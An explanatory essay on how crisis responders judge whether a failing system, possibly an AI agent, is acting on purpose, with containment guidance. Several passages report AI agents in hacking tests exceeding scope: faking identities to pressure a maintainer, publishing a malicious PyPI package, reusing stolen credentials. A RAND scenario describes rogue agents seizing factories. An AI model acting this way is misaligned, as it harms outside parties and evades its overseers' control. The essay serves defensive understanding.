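# How crisis responders judge whether a malfunctioning system is acting with intent

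## What a responder is asking when a system seems to act on purpose

When an automated system fails in an alarming way, the people handling it have to judge whether someone or something is causing the failure deliberately. For example, an operator at a water-treatment plant might switch off a pump and see it start again half a minute later. If it restarts after she switches it off a second time, she might ask, "Is it doing this on purpose?"

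The pump could be restarting for any of four reasons. The tank's level sensor may have corroded and be giving the controller a false reading, so the controller starts the pump to correct a problem that doesn't exist. That would be a fault, a breakdown in hardware, software or data that serves no one's purpose. Or the pump may be in automatic mode, where the stop button ends only the current cycle and the controller begins another whenever the water passes a set mark. That would be instructed behaviour, which is alarming conduct that follows from the system's design, settings, instructions or the operator's own input. A stranger may have logged in over the remote-maintenance link and be sending start commands. That would be a human attack, in which a person deliberately causes the failure through the system. Finally, the plant may have given an AI agent the job of keeping the tank level steady,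 and the agent may be restarting the pump through an interface that nobody meant it to use. That would be unsanctioned pursuit, in which an AI agent chooses means or ends that nobody approved.

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by using software tools in many steps, with little or no human direction between steps. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* defines the term similarly in a story about agents that acted online in ways their testers had not approved.

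The operator is a responder, meaning anyone who must act on a failing system without knowing why it is failing. Pilots, security engineers and government officials can all be responders, and so can people who never agreed to the role. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, discovered that agents in one of its tests had been acting against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how its security team noticed odd data transfers and staff shut the test down within about an hour. The maintainer of an open-source project, who rejected malicious code that one of the agents had submitted, was also a responder and may not have known that an AI agent was involved.

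The four explanations can look identical from the control panel, as can explanations for much larger events. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, warned of a breach that same month, and ITPro describes days of speculation about an "external AI agent". The agent turned out to belong to OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, which had been testing its own models' hacking abilities, though the phrase fits a criminal using an AI tool quite well.

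Engineers already have a way to separate faults from instructed behaviour. *Dependability and its Threats*, by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, defines a service failure as a departure from correct service, which happens either because the system did not comply with its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. The corroded sensor causes the first kind of failure. An automatic mode causes the second kind if its designers never considered that someone might need the pump to stay off. If they did consider it, and the operator has forgotten what the manual says, then the system has not failed by this definition, though the operator will probably still think it has when she sees water on the floor.

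For AI systems, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes misuse, where a human has bad intent, from misalignment, where the AI does, and from mistakes, where there is no adversary. It separates them because defences against bad human actors differ greatly from defences against bad AI actors, while ordinary testing works well against mistakes. Misuse is common enough that the presence of an AI agent doesn't rule out a human attack. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers eight months in which the company disrupted attempts to use its Claude models for purposes including cyber operations, scams and surveillance. Looking only for bad intent can miss cases that matter, though. The operator needs to know that an agent is restarting the pump, even though the agent may bear nobody any ill will.

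### When two explanations hold at once

More than one explanation can be true at once. For example, the sensor may have corroded while an AI agent, acting on the false reading, is also bypassing the stop button. Replacing the sensor would end tonight's restarts, but the agent would still treat the stop button as an obstacle.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a Claude model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to its instructions, the model had no internet access. A misconfiguration meant that it did, and in three incidents the models got into real organisations' systems. In a later and fuller assessment, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the incidents would not have occurred had the test environments been properly isolated. It also found that the models had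 been reckless, meaning they were willing to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. Both findings can be true, because the break-ins depended on the open connection, but they would have been much less extensive if the models had stopped at the first good sign of a real target.

AISI's case shows why it matters to keep looking after finding a first cause. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. That misconfiguration does not explain the other runs, in which an agent had the instructions it needed to solve the task as intended and went out of bounds anyway.

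### What people mean by "on purpose"

In 1997 Bertram Malle and Joshua Knobe gave people twenty short descriptions of behaviour and asked how intentional each one was. About half of the participants first read a definition of "intentional". Participants agreed equally closely with or without the definition, so people seem to share a concept of intentional action already. *Judging Mens Rea* (Malle and Nelson, 2003) summarises the experiments that identified the components of that concept.

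When 159 students defined acting intentionally, their answers fell almost entirely into four groups. The person has to want some outcome (desire), think that the action will lead to it (belief), decide to perform the action (intention), and know what they are doing while they do it (awareness). Their definitions left out skill, but skill strongly affected judgments in an experiment. Students read about David, who flips a coin, wants tails, and knows that tails means going to a film he would like to see. Only 3% said he made the coin land on tails intentionally when he had no special control over coins, compared with 76% when he had the skill to do so.

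People can treat repeated success as evidence of skill. In another story, a darts novice hit a very difficult target on his first throw. Only 16% called the first hit intentional when he missed badly on the next throw, compared with 55% when he hit the target again. Repetition can mislead a responder because a corroded sensor can restart a pump many times without any intent.

People tend to treat a desire as something that goes into reasoning, and an intention as a decision about one's own action that comes out of it. In *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, Malle and Knobe (2001) asked students to supply the missing verb in "Carl ___ to make a large charity donation". When the sentence followed from Carl's wish to look generous, 97% chose "decide", "plan" or "intend". When it came with the remark that Carl didn't know much about charities, which suggested he was still deliberating,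 43% chose one of those verbs.

By these criteria, the pump agent would probably count as acting intentionally. Its task gives it something like a desire, and it represents the restart as a way to keep the level steady. It selects the restart, can carry it out reliably, and keeps track of having done so. The criteria don't require malice. They also don't require the agent to know that the act is wrong, because awareness in Malle and Knobe's sense is only awareness of performing the action.

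One of the Anthropic incidents shows that a system can act deliberately without intending to hit a particular victim. A model called Claude Mythos 5 tried to win its exercise by publishing a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package, including one at a security company that, Anthropic says, the model did not know existed when it uploaded the code. The model published the package deliberately, in the ordinary sense of the word. It was not targeting that company at first, although it then used the credentials it had obtained there. Whether it understood that it was doing damage in the real world is a separate and much harder question.

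People don't reliably separate these questions. Knobe and Burra (2006) argue in *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action* that people decide whether someone had an intention based on what they believe about that person's mental state, but that whether they call the act intentional depends partly on how good or bad it was. A responder looking at serious damage may therefore be readier to say "it did this intentionally" without having learned anything new about how the system came to act, so "What did it decide to do?" is a safer question.

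Whether a responder thinks a system is acting on purpose affects what they try next. Malle (1997), in *People's Folk Theory of Behavior*, found that people explain intentional behaviour by the actor's reasons and unintentional behaviour by mechanical causes. He argues that people try to change intentional behaviour by changing those reasons, through commands, persuasion or negotiation. These methods can't fix a corroded sensor, but telling an AI agent in its instructions that the stop button is final might work.

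The explanation people are given for an act also affects whether they judge it intentional. Malle gave people an ambiguous act, "Anne drove above the speed limit", with either a reason or a cause. They judged it intentional when they read a reason and unintentional when they read a cause. AI agents typically supply reasons for what they do, because the model produces text while working out what to do. This text, called its chain of thought, may not reflect what drives the action. People's stated reasons can be unreliable too, as in Malle's example of a schoolboy who explains a fight by whatever reason is most likely to appease his teachers. Anthropic's models kept writing that they were in a simulation, and in its first report the company treated this as what they believed. In the later assessment, it conceded that it should not have made such strong claims on that basis alone.

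### When it makes sense to treat a system as having goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argues that words like "want" and "believe" apply to machines wherever using them lets us predict behavior well. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Someone taking the physical stance works from the thing's materials and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. Someone taking the design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will behave as its makers designed it to. Almost anyone can predict an alarm clock this way, but predicting what it will do when filled with liquid helium requires physics. Someone taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it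 will act to get what it wants.

The stance has to yield predictions we didn't already have, or it would make everything an agent. Dennett raises this worry himself, using the lectern in his lecture room as an example. Suppose the lectern believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to remain there. We could then correctly predict that it will stay put, but the prediction is worthless because everybody knew that already.

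If the pump is in automatic mode, the operator can already predict from its settings when it will restart, so saying that it "wants" to run adds nothing. An AI agent has no such settings to read. But if she assumes that it is trying to keep the tank level steady, she can predict that closing the interface it has been using will lead it to look for another way to start the pump, or perhaps to open a valve. Dennett holds that anyone is free to adopt the intentional stance, but that whether it succeeds is an objective fact.

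However, correctly predicting that a system will look for another way in doesn't show whether the goal belongs to the system or to a human intruder, who would do the same. It also doesn't show whether the system has inner experience. The *Precis of the intentional stance* (1988) counts any system that the strategy predicts and explains as an intentional system, "whatever its innards", and *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) reproduces a passage in which Dennett sets aside the question of whether computers can be conscious. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay applying the idea to AI safety, recommends asking how much sense it makes to consider a system an agent, given what one knows, instead of arguing about whether it "is" one. This seems right for a responder, who needs to know what the system will do if she blocks it.

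Dennett's approach is weakest when a system malfunctions, which is when responders need it most. He concedes that it breaks down in such cases, just as no wiring diagram describes a partly melted amplifier, and that there may be no fact of the matter about exactly what the system believes. A stricter realist would say that the system does have a definite belief but the method can't find it. The dispute has little bearing on whether to cut an agent's access, but it matters a lot to anyone who later wants to say what the agent "really" knew.

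### Unsanctioned means and unsanctioned ends

An AI agent uses unsanctioned means when it is given a goal and chooses a way to pursue it that nobody approved, as the pump agent did. It has unsanctioned ends when it pursues a goal that nobody gave it. This would be true of the pump agent if it began altering customers' bills for no reason connected with the tank.

In the well-documented incidents of 2026, the harmful actions look like means to complete an assigned task. The agent in AISI's most serious case invented several identities and used them to press a real maintainer into accepting malicious code, in order to solve the challenge AISI had set. OpenAI similarly said that its models broke into Hugging Face while trying to complete security tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Anthropic found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned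 task. OpenAI and Anthropic were describing their own products, and this is the more comfortable finding for a developer, but AISI had no model of its own to defend and came to the same view. Still, all of these agents had been assigned hacking exercises, so the cases provide little evidence about agents doing other work.

The distinction can be hard to draw because an agent picks up smaller goals along the way. Claude Mythos 5 looked for money, without being asked to, because it needed to pay for a phone number to get an email address, which it needed for a PyPI account. When it found a free email provider, it used that instead, as one would expect if money was a means. An agent that kept collecting money after it no longer needed it would be much more worrying.

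An agent that uses unsanctioned means to complete an assigned task can do as much harm as one with an unsanctioned goal, but its actions are easier to anticipate. A responder who knows the task can identify what is keeping the agent from finishing it, and withdrawing the task should remove the motive. Neither approach helps much when nobody knows the agent's goal.

### Two ways to be wrong

Over-attribution is seeing intent where there is none. Suppose the operator decides that an intruder is restarting the pump, cuts the remote link and calls the police. The corroded sensor goes unrepaired, and the engineer who could have diagnosed it from home can no longer connect. This is an easy mistake to make because people readily see minds in machines.

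Under-attribution is treating a deliberate act as a fault or as routine. If there is an intruder and the operator orders a new sensor, the intruder keeps access to the plant while the operator waits for it. The main harm is delay, which can be long. According to Axios, OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face breach. Anyone who dismisses such a sign as normal test activity loses those weeks, though the mistake is understandable when the agent has been assigned to hack.

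A responder who tries too hard to avoid over-attributing intent will under-attribute it more often, and vice versa, so it helps to put a probability on each judgement and revise it as evidence comes in. She is well calibrated if about 70% of the cases she judges 70% likely to be deliberate turn out to be so. If only 40% do, she is over-attributing intent, and if 95% do, she is under-attributing it. But a responder can be well calibrated without being able to tell deliberate cases from the rest. If one alarm in twenty is deliberate, someone who says "5%" every time is perfectly calibrated, but that doesn't help determine whether the pump's behaviour is deliberate.

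Responders can also score a forecast only if someone can eventually establish whether it was right. AISI counted 19 actions outside the scope of its test, spread over 10 of 122 runs, but could not say for certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. A responder who had put 70% on "an agent took a route that nobody approved" could mark that forecast as correct, but could not score a 70% forecast that "the agent knew it was deceiving real people".

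## What to do before the cause is known

The operator at the water plant can deal with the water on her floor before she knows how likely each cause is. Some actions are right whether a sensor has corroded, the controller is following its settings, an intruder is sending commands or an AI agent has started the equipment without being told to. She should take those actions first, because they limit the damage and give her time to find the cause.

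### Actions that are right whatever the cause

Her first job is to control the pump without relying on the failing system. She might switch the motor to local control or open its breaker, then watch the tank by eye. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023) lists switching to manual operation among the responses a plant should consider, along with adding staff to check data by hand. (Operational technology means computers that monitor and control physical equipment.) The extra staff matter because an operator who runs the plant by hand still relies on readings, which may be wrong.

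Pilots memorise the opening steps of certain emergency checklists, called memory items, which they must carry out before consulting the written checklist. When a cabin loses pressure, they put on their oxygen masks whether a seal failed, someone set the pressurisation wrongly or a bomb went off. The drill for a runaway stabiliser, which became widely known after the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, includes cutting electric power to the motor that moves it. Pilots have to identify what the aircraft is doing before they can use a memory item, but they don't have to know why.

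Next, the operator should limit what the system can reach. She can unplug the remote-maintenance link, which Stouffer and colleagues suggest labelling in advance so that staff can find it quickly. Engineers who normally help from home will then have to drive in. If an AI agent has access to the plant, she should withdraw all its passwords and network access, not just close the interface it has been using.

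She should then stop the run if stopping it would do little harm. A test of an AI agent is usually safe to stop because nobody is waiting for its output, although OpenAI decided not to stop one of its evaluations. Live systems are harder to stop safely. An agent halfway through moving a hospital's records may leave them split between two databases, and the controller that runs the pump may also be dosing the chlorine. Someone has to have the authority to make that decision at any hour. An organisation's policy should state which roles may disconnect or shut down equipment, according to *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current incident guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For sites without permanent staff, Stouffer and colleagues suggest designing in a remote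 shutdown. That's sensible, but a responder who has already cut the remote link can't use it.

Responders should next preserve records, including records of their own actions. NIST, in a separate framework for investigating incidents in industrial plants, gives the example of rising pressure in a system. Investigators need to know whether an operator closed a valve by hand or malware changed a value in the controller, and they may not be able to tell unless the operator wrote it down, if only in a paper logbook. Computer logs are easy to alter, so the framework recommends copying them to read-only storage as they come in. For an AI agent, the equivalent records are its instructions, its written reasoning, every command it sent and the exact version of the model. Investigators need these to reconstruct what the agent was responding to.

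Finally, she should call other people. Stouffer and colleagues recommend a contact list that covers the plant's managers, safety staff, equipment suppliers and neighbours. The response plan should be kept on paper or on a computer with no network connection, because an attacker could otherwise tamper with it. NIST's framework warns that someone may change the system during an incident without telling the rest of the team. If maintenance staff, control engineers and security analysts are all working on one pump, an unreported change could easily cause another unexplained restart.

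### When containment does harm of its own

Industrial engineers object that the response itself can do damage. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, warns that standard office-computing responses can do more harm than good in a plant, and that a badly planned response can turn an attack into a "self-inflicted control system outage". *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack* (Powell, Pease and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network security device that accidentally blocks a safety function. Stouffer and colleagues point out that cutting all outside communication to a controller can also disconnect the screens operators use to monitor it.

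Stouffer and colleagues recommend a quick risk assessment before anyone isolates a system, since isolation may not be possible without affecting safety. This is also why manual control comes first in the order above, because an operator who can already run the pump by hand loses much less when the network goes down. After that, she should disconnect only as much as is needed to stop the harm, preferably in a way she can reverse.

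Containment can also destroy evidence. Switching off a computer erases its working memory, which may hold the only trace of an intruder. According to NIST's framework, engineers can also find it hard to understand a controller's program without watching it run. But a responder can often disconnect a machine without switching it off. The lab procedures that Powell and colleagues list include taking a suspect virtual machine off the network and then saving a snapshot, a copy of its current state. This cuts off the intruder's access while preserving evidence for investigators. Pausing an AI agent without deleting its working environment should have much the same effect.

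The decision is harder when investigators want the incident to continue so that they can watch. Nelson and colleagues accept that response teams have to balance quick recovery against observing the attacker. Some organisations divert an attacker into an isolated copy of their systems to do this. Nelson and colleagues tell them to consult their lawyers first, and warn that delay can be dangerous because the attacker may gain more access or break into other machines. It's hard to see how an operator could justify the delay while a pump is flooding her plant. A better approach, from NIST's framework, is to collect data routinely before anything goes wrong, so that the team can restore service quickly and do the slow analysis in a separate laboratory.

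### What the guidance assumes about the cause

Much of the published guidance applies to only some of the possible causes. Nelson and colleagues cover cybersecurity incidents, which they define as involving a threat to information or systems "without lawful authority" or a breach of law or policy. A corroded sensor meets neither condition, but an AI agent that breaks the rules for using a system might count, even though nobody attacked anything. The operator can't know whether this guidance covers her problem until she knows something about its cause.

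Operators can judge much of an incident's urgency before they know its cause. Nelson and colleagues suggest basing that judgement on factors such as how critical the equipment is, how the incident has affected operations and data, how far it has progressed, and how easily the organisation can recover. The attacker's identity and character are also a factor, but the operator can assess most of the others without knowing who or what is responsible.

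According to a passage in NIST's industrial framework headed "Is it a Malfunction or an Attack?", malfunctions may be more frequent than attacks, and attacks usually begin with symptoms similar to those of a malfunction. A plant could guard against mistaking attacks for malfunctions by treating every malfunction as a possible attack, but the false alarms would wear out its response team.

Under the framework, responders escalate in stages. The control room or the security team starts a short analysis, tells the other what it has seen and tries to keep the data intact. If both agree that the malfunction is ordinary, they fix it and return to work. If they don't, technical support inspects the system with the security team, and if that doesn't settle the matter, managers decide whether to declare a suspected attack. An event that looks very unusual can go to the managers immediately. This seems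 a good way to keep the question open without treating every broken valve as an emergency, but it could miss an attack that both teams mistake for an ordinary malfunction. The process also leads to either technical support or a cyberattack response, and neither is well suited to an AI agent that restarts a pump to do its job.

Training has a similar gap. Powell and colleagues list hardware failure and human error alongside malware and malicious insiders as sources of trouble in factories. But all three scenarios they act out on a small production line in their laboratory simulate malicious incidents. A team that rehearses only these will get little practice with an alarm that turns out to come from a faulty sensor.

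### Where the right action depends on the cause

Once the plant is safe, the operator faces decisions that she can't make well without some idea of the cause.

| Action | Fault | Instructed behaviour | Human attack | Unsanctioned pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restart automatic control | After repairing the part | After changing the setting or instruction | After removing the intruder's access and checking the backups | After changing the agent's task or closing its routes |
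| Trust the displays or the system's own account | Only after checking them by hand | Usually, and the settings may explain everything | No, because the intruder may have altered them | Only as a lead to check against records that the agent couldn't edit |
| Hunt for an intruder | No | No | Yes, on every connected machine | No, but look for accounts, passwords and programs that the agent left behind |
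| Warn outsiders | The maker and other owners of the part | The maker, if the design misleads people | Police, regulators and other likely targets | The developer and anyone whose systems the agent reached |
| Retaliate | No | No | Only a government, and only when it knows who did it | No, because there is nobody to punish or deter |

A wrong guess about the cause is likely to do harm soonest when responders restart the system. Replacing a faulty sensor may fix a pump, but if an intruder is responsible, restarting the pump gives them control of it again. Nelson and colleagues therefore advise checking backups for signs of tampering before using them, and dealing with the root cause before returning a restored system to service. An AI agent that is given the same task and meets the same obstacle will quite possibly do the same thing again.

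Distrusting the displays also carries a risk. If the pump is in automatic mode, the panel probably shows it, but an operator who has decided that an intruder is faking the screen will ignore the one indicator that would have solved her problem. Checking one reading by hand takes little effort and helps whatever the cause. A full search for an intruder takes a lot of effort, and Nelson and colleagues warn that a superficial one can let an attack continue indefinitely on machines that nobody examined.

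### How much the answer is worth

Knowing whether a system acted on purpose is useful only to the extent that it improves the choice of action. Decision theorists call this improvement the value of information. To calculate it, the operator works out the expected loss from each action, which is the average of its losses under each explanation, weighted by how probable each explanation is. She then compares the lowest expected loss available now with the loss she would expect if she could learn the cause before choosing. The figures in the following examples are invented.

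Suppose that running the pump by hand costs $1,000 a day in overtime, whatever the cause. Leaving it in automatic while the tank overflows costs $5,000 if the cause is a fault or instructed behaviour, $20,000 if it's an agent and $80,000 if it's an intruder. Running the pump by hand is cheaper in all four cases, so learning the cause wouldn't change the operator's choice at this point, and she doesn't need to estimate probabilities. Investigating the cause before going to the breaker would only waste time.

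By the next morning the pump is running safely by hand, and she has to decide how to bring back automatic control. To keep the sums short, suppose she has narrowed the cause to a fault, at 80%, or a human attack, at 20%. She can replace the sensor and restart, which costs $2,000 if the sensor was at fault but $100,000 if an intruder is still there. Or she can rebuild everything, with a new sensor, a clean controller and new passwords, for $30,000 in either case. The expected costs are:

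- Replace the sensor and restart: 0.8 × $2,000 + 0.2 × $100,000 = $21,600
- Rebuild everything: $30,000
- Learn the cause, then choose: 0.8 × $2,000 + 0.2 × $30,000 = $7,600

If she has to choose without knowing the cause, she should replace the sensor. But knowing the cause for certain would save her $14,000 on average, and running the pump by hand costs $1,000 a day, so it's worth waiting up to fourteen days to find out.

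Real investigations are less reliable. Suppose this one would detect three intruders in four and never raise a false alarm. She would then find an intruder 15% of the time and rebuild. Otherwise she would restart, with a small risk that the investigation had missed an intruder. The total expected cost would be $11,100. The investigation would still be worth $10,500, enough to justify about ten days' delay. But if the chance of an attack were only 1%, even a perfect answer would be worth just $700, which is less than one day of overtime, so she should replace the sensor without investigating.

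This rule also applies to holding an attacker responsible or learning whether an AI agent is safe to use, since somebody will later have to decide whether to prosecute or whether to return the agent to service. An answer that wouldn't change anything tonight can therefore matter a great deal next month. That is a good reason to preserve records early, when it takes little effort, even if nobody needs them yet.

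### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

The answer matters much more when the responder is a government that might go to war over it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND, a US research organisation, ran four times over two months from spring 2025. In each two-hour run, a different group played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the US president's most senior security advisers. A facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The 50 participants were 17 current or former government officials and 33 analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The groups ranged from one with a single official among twelve participants to one made up entirely of officials.

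The participants first learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody knew who was behind it. The groups considered China, terrorists and a rogue AI agent, among other possibilities, and the response they wanted depended heavily on which they thought was responsible.

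If China was behind the attack, participants regarded it as an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were behind it, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If an AI agent was behind it, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the agent from spreading. The United States would find it very difficult to mobilise against China while seeking close cooperation with it, so participants in every run wanted the government to get better at tracing AI-enabled attacks. They also wanted a way to tell whether an attack by an AI agent was an accident.

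They did find some actions that made sense whoever was responsible, which Smith and colleagues call "no-regret" responses. These were to strengthen the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and military systems, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. This is the operator's list on a national scale, although isolating a data centre would cut off everyone who depends on it. Participants asked for better estimates of how such emergency measures would affect the economy. They also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action.

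The second part was set a week later. The groups learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, had since spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking over factories. The agents didn't communicate, and nobody knew their motives. In every run participants now wanted international cooperation, including with China, and many of the military options against other states no longer made sense. Participants also wanted to strike back at the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They asked for a better understanding of a rogue agent's motivations so that they could try to communicate with it.

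The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a similar exercise in Washington that April, in which a possible loss of control at an AI company became entangled with signs of foreign interference. One attendee, Peter Huang, said that no plan or manual existed for such events and that a comprehensive one seemed impossible to write. He may be right about a comprehensive plan, but a government could at least prepare the several actions that RAND's groups agreed on without knowing the culprit.

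RAND's exercise is good evidence that informed people want very different things depending on whom they blame, but much weaker evidence of what a real government would do. The participants, most of them analysts, risked nothing and had two hours. RAND also wrote attribution into the scenario as a problem and asked the groups how to respond to it, so it's not surprising that they found it important. The four runs can't support precise comparisons, because RAND's staff changed the scenario slightly between runs and drew the findings from discussion notes.

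The scenario can't show how likely such an attack is either, since RAND chose to focus on loss of control. More importantly, participants were told the cause as a confirmed fact in the second part, and it was the same in all four runs. No group had to act on an attribution that was 70% likely, or discover that it had mobilised against the wrong country. RAND says participants in future runs may be able to trace the attack quickly. If some groups could and others couldn't, comparing their decisions would give a rough idea of how useful it is to know the cause.

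## Why a failing machine looks as if it means it

People readily see intent in moving objects, even ones that plainly have none. In 1944 the psychologists Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a short silent film in which a big triangle, a small triangle and a small circle move around a rectangle with a flap in one side. They had cut the shapes out of cardboard and moved them by hand between frames, as Gottschall (2021) explains in *Our storytelling nature*. They asked the first 34 viewers to describe what happened. Only one described the film almost entirely in geometric terms, according to Heider and Simmel's *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*. The others described living beings, usually people.

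Heider and Simmel told a second group to treat the shapes as people and asked what each was like. The answers agreed closely. According to UC San Diego's teaching site, the *Heider-Simmel Response Explorer*, 97% in the 1944 study described the big triangle as aggressive or a bully, and 75% described the circle as fearful or meek. So if everyone in a control room feels that the pump is fighting them, their agreement is weak evidence that it is, because they have all watched the same pump.

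The viewers were partly right to see intent in the big triangle's behaviour, because two psychologists had planned every movement, but they attributed that intent to the triangle. A responder can make a similar mistake by attributing the purposes of an intruder, or of the engineer who chose the machine's settings, to the machine itself.

Psychologists call this tendency anthropomorphism. In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) propose that when people do it depends on three factors. The first is how easily a thing brings human beings to mind, for example because it has a face or a voice. The second is the wish to explain and understand what it does, which they call effectance motivation. The third is the wish for company, and *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* confirmed, with 178 people, that lonelier people see more humanlike traits in things such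 as alarm clocks. The second factor matters most here, because an operator with water on her floor is mainly trying to work out what the pump will do next.

Waytz (2010) writes in *Causes and consequences of mind perception* that a car seems mindless when it responds predictably to its driver, but might seem to have a mind of its own if it lurches forward when the driver brakes. If that's right, the impression of intent comes from the driver's failure to predict what the car will do, and almost any serious malfunction will produce it.

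### Trouble, prediction and control

Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues tested the idea in 2010 with six experiments, which the programming blog *Object Thinking* (2012) describes. The first is closest to a responder's situation. Half the participants rated how much their computer seemed to have a mind of its own, and the other half rated how much it seemed to have its own beliefs and desires. All of them also reported how often they had problems with the computer or its software. People who reported more problems attributed more of a mind to their computer, whichever question they answered.

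That is only a correlation. Someone who already thinks of her computer as stubborn may remember more of its failures, and someone who understands computers poorly may have more trouble with them and fewer ways to explain it. The next experiment addressed this by giving some gadgets two descriptions. The gadget did the same thing in both, but only one made its behaviour sound as if the user controlled it. Participants saw more intention, free will, consciousness and emotion in the gadgets they felt less able to control. The third experiment repeated this with participants in a brain scanner.

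In the fourth, participants asked a robot yes-or-no questions. It answered yes and no equally often for some of them and gave mostly one answer for others. Those who got the even mix saw more of a mind in the robot but didn't rate it as stronger or more efficient, so they weren't just giving it higher marks for everything. However, a robot that varies its answers may also seem to be listening more than one that says yes to nearly every question, so the participants may have been responding to apparent thoughtfulness as much as to unpredictability.

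The fifth experiment avoids that problem. Participants watched videos of a robot that began a task but didn't finish it, and they guessed what it would do next. The researchers offered some of them $1 for each correct guess, and those participants saw the robot as more humanlike, although everyone had watched the same videos. A small incentive was enough to change how people saw the robot, and responders usually have far more at stake.

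The last experiment tested what people gain from seeing a mind in something. Participants watched a dog, a robot, a set of moving shapes and an alarm clock that drives around the room. They wrote about two of these as if they were human and about the other two objectively. Afterwards, they felt better able to understand and predict the humanised pair. Waytz (2013) admits in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human* that nobody knows whether they really were. If saying that the pump "wants" to run makes a responder feel that she understands it, she may stop looking for the corroded sensor, even though she has learned nothing about the pump.

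She may also expect the trouble to continue. Waytz cites research in which describing the stock market in human terms made people more confident that its trends would persist.

These experiments don't cleanly separate the ability to predict a machine from the ability to control it, and a malfunction can take away either. The gadget descriptions, for example, varied the user's control, yet Waytz presents the experiment as a test of predictability. The difference matters for the pump in the running example. Once it has restarted a few times, half a minute after each stop, the operator can predict the next restart but can't prevent it.

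Other research suggests that control and predictability can each matter. Barrett and Johnson (2003) had people watch marbles moved by an electromagnet. Those who operated the magnet rarely described the marbles as having intentions, and those who didn't were significantly more likely to. Control made the difference, though the operators also knew exactly why the marbles were moving. Waytz describes two studies of prediction. In one, people saw more humanlike traits in a dog that moved unpredictably than in one that moved predictably. In the other, by a different team, people who expected to meet an unpredictable robot anthropomorphised it more than people who expected a predictable one.

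If control matters in its own right, switching the pump to manual might weaken the operator's sense that it is defying her, as well as stopping the flood. That would be a good reason to trust her judgement of the cause more after the switch than before, but nobody seems to have tested this on real operators.

### Bad outcomes

Alarming failures usually have bad results, which may also encourage people to see intent. Carey Morewedge (2009) had participants play games in which they exchanged money with an unknown partner. When they lost money or got an unfair share, they were more likely to infer that the partner was an intentional agent and not a mindless computer. Waytz attributes this to people feeling a greater need to explain bad outcomes than good ones.

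But the amount of damage is a poor guide to its cause. A corroded sensor that causes a flood in a chemical store does more harm than an intruder who switches off a light.

The effect doesn't always appear. Jia, Wu and Sundar (2022), in *Do We Blame it on the Machine?*, sent 31 students on a treasure hunt with a phone app that they introduced as an intelligent teammate. They told each student, regardless of performance, that they had come either first or 68th out of 74. The result made no significant difference to how strongly students agreed that the app "deliberately acted in the given way". Less sociable students saw less intent in the app when told they had lost. With so few participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect, so it doesn't refute Morewedge, but it suggests that the effect depends on the setting. In his games the question was whether there was a person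 on the other side, while these students knew they were using an app.

Blaming a machine is also different from thinking it acted on purpose. *How Humans Judge Machines* (Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues, 2021) compared people's reactions to the same event when a human caused it and when a machine did, and found that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. A responder who is furious with the pump may therefore be reacting to the water, without any view on whether the pump meant to cause it. People also blame computers to protect their pride. In several experiments that van der Woerdt and Haselager review, participants blamed the computer when a shared game went badly and took the credit when it went well. People can do this without believing that the computer has a mind.

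Seeing a mind in a machine does not always make people more suspicious of it. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* describes a driving-simulator experiment in which some participants rode in a self-driving car with a name, Iris, and a woman's voice. When the researchers staged an accident, these riders blamed the car and its makers considerably less than people who drove themselves did. They had also rated the car as more intelligent and trustworthy. A well-spoken AI agent might get the same benefit of the doubt, whether or not it deserves it.

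### Haste and danger

Responders often have to judge quickly. In *It's No Accident*, Evelyn Rosset (2008) gave people sentences about things usually done by accident, such as "He broke the vase", and asked whether the person had done it on purpose or by accident. Participants who had to answer quickly said "on purpose" more often than those who had longer. Rosset concluded that people see actions as intentional by default and need time and effort to override this.

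The evidence for a general default to seeing intent is mixed. Hughes, Sandry and Trafimow (2012) argued against it in *Intentional Inferences Are Not More Likely than Unintentional Ones*. Rosset's sentences were also about people, who sometimes do break vases deliberately. In later work that is closer to the case of a machine, she and Deborah Kelemen found that adults whose attention was under strain were more willing to accept explanations of natural events in terms of purpose, much as young children are. So a tired operator handling five alarms at once has some reason to distrust her first explanation, though the size of the effect in a control room is unknown.

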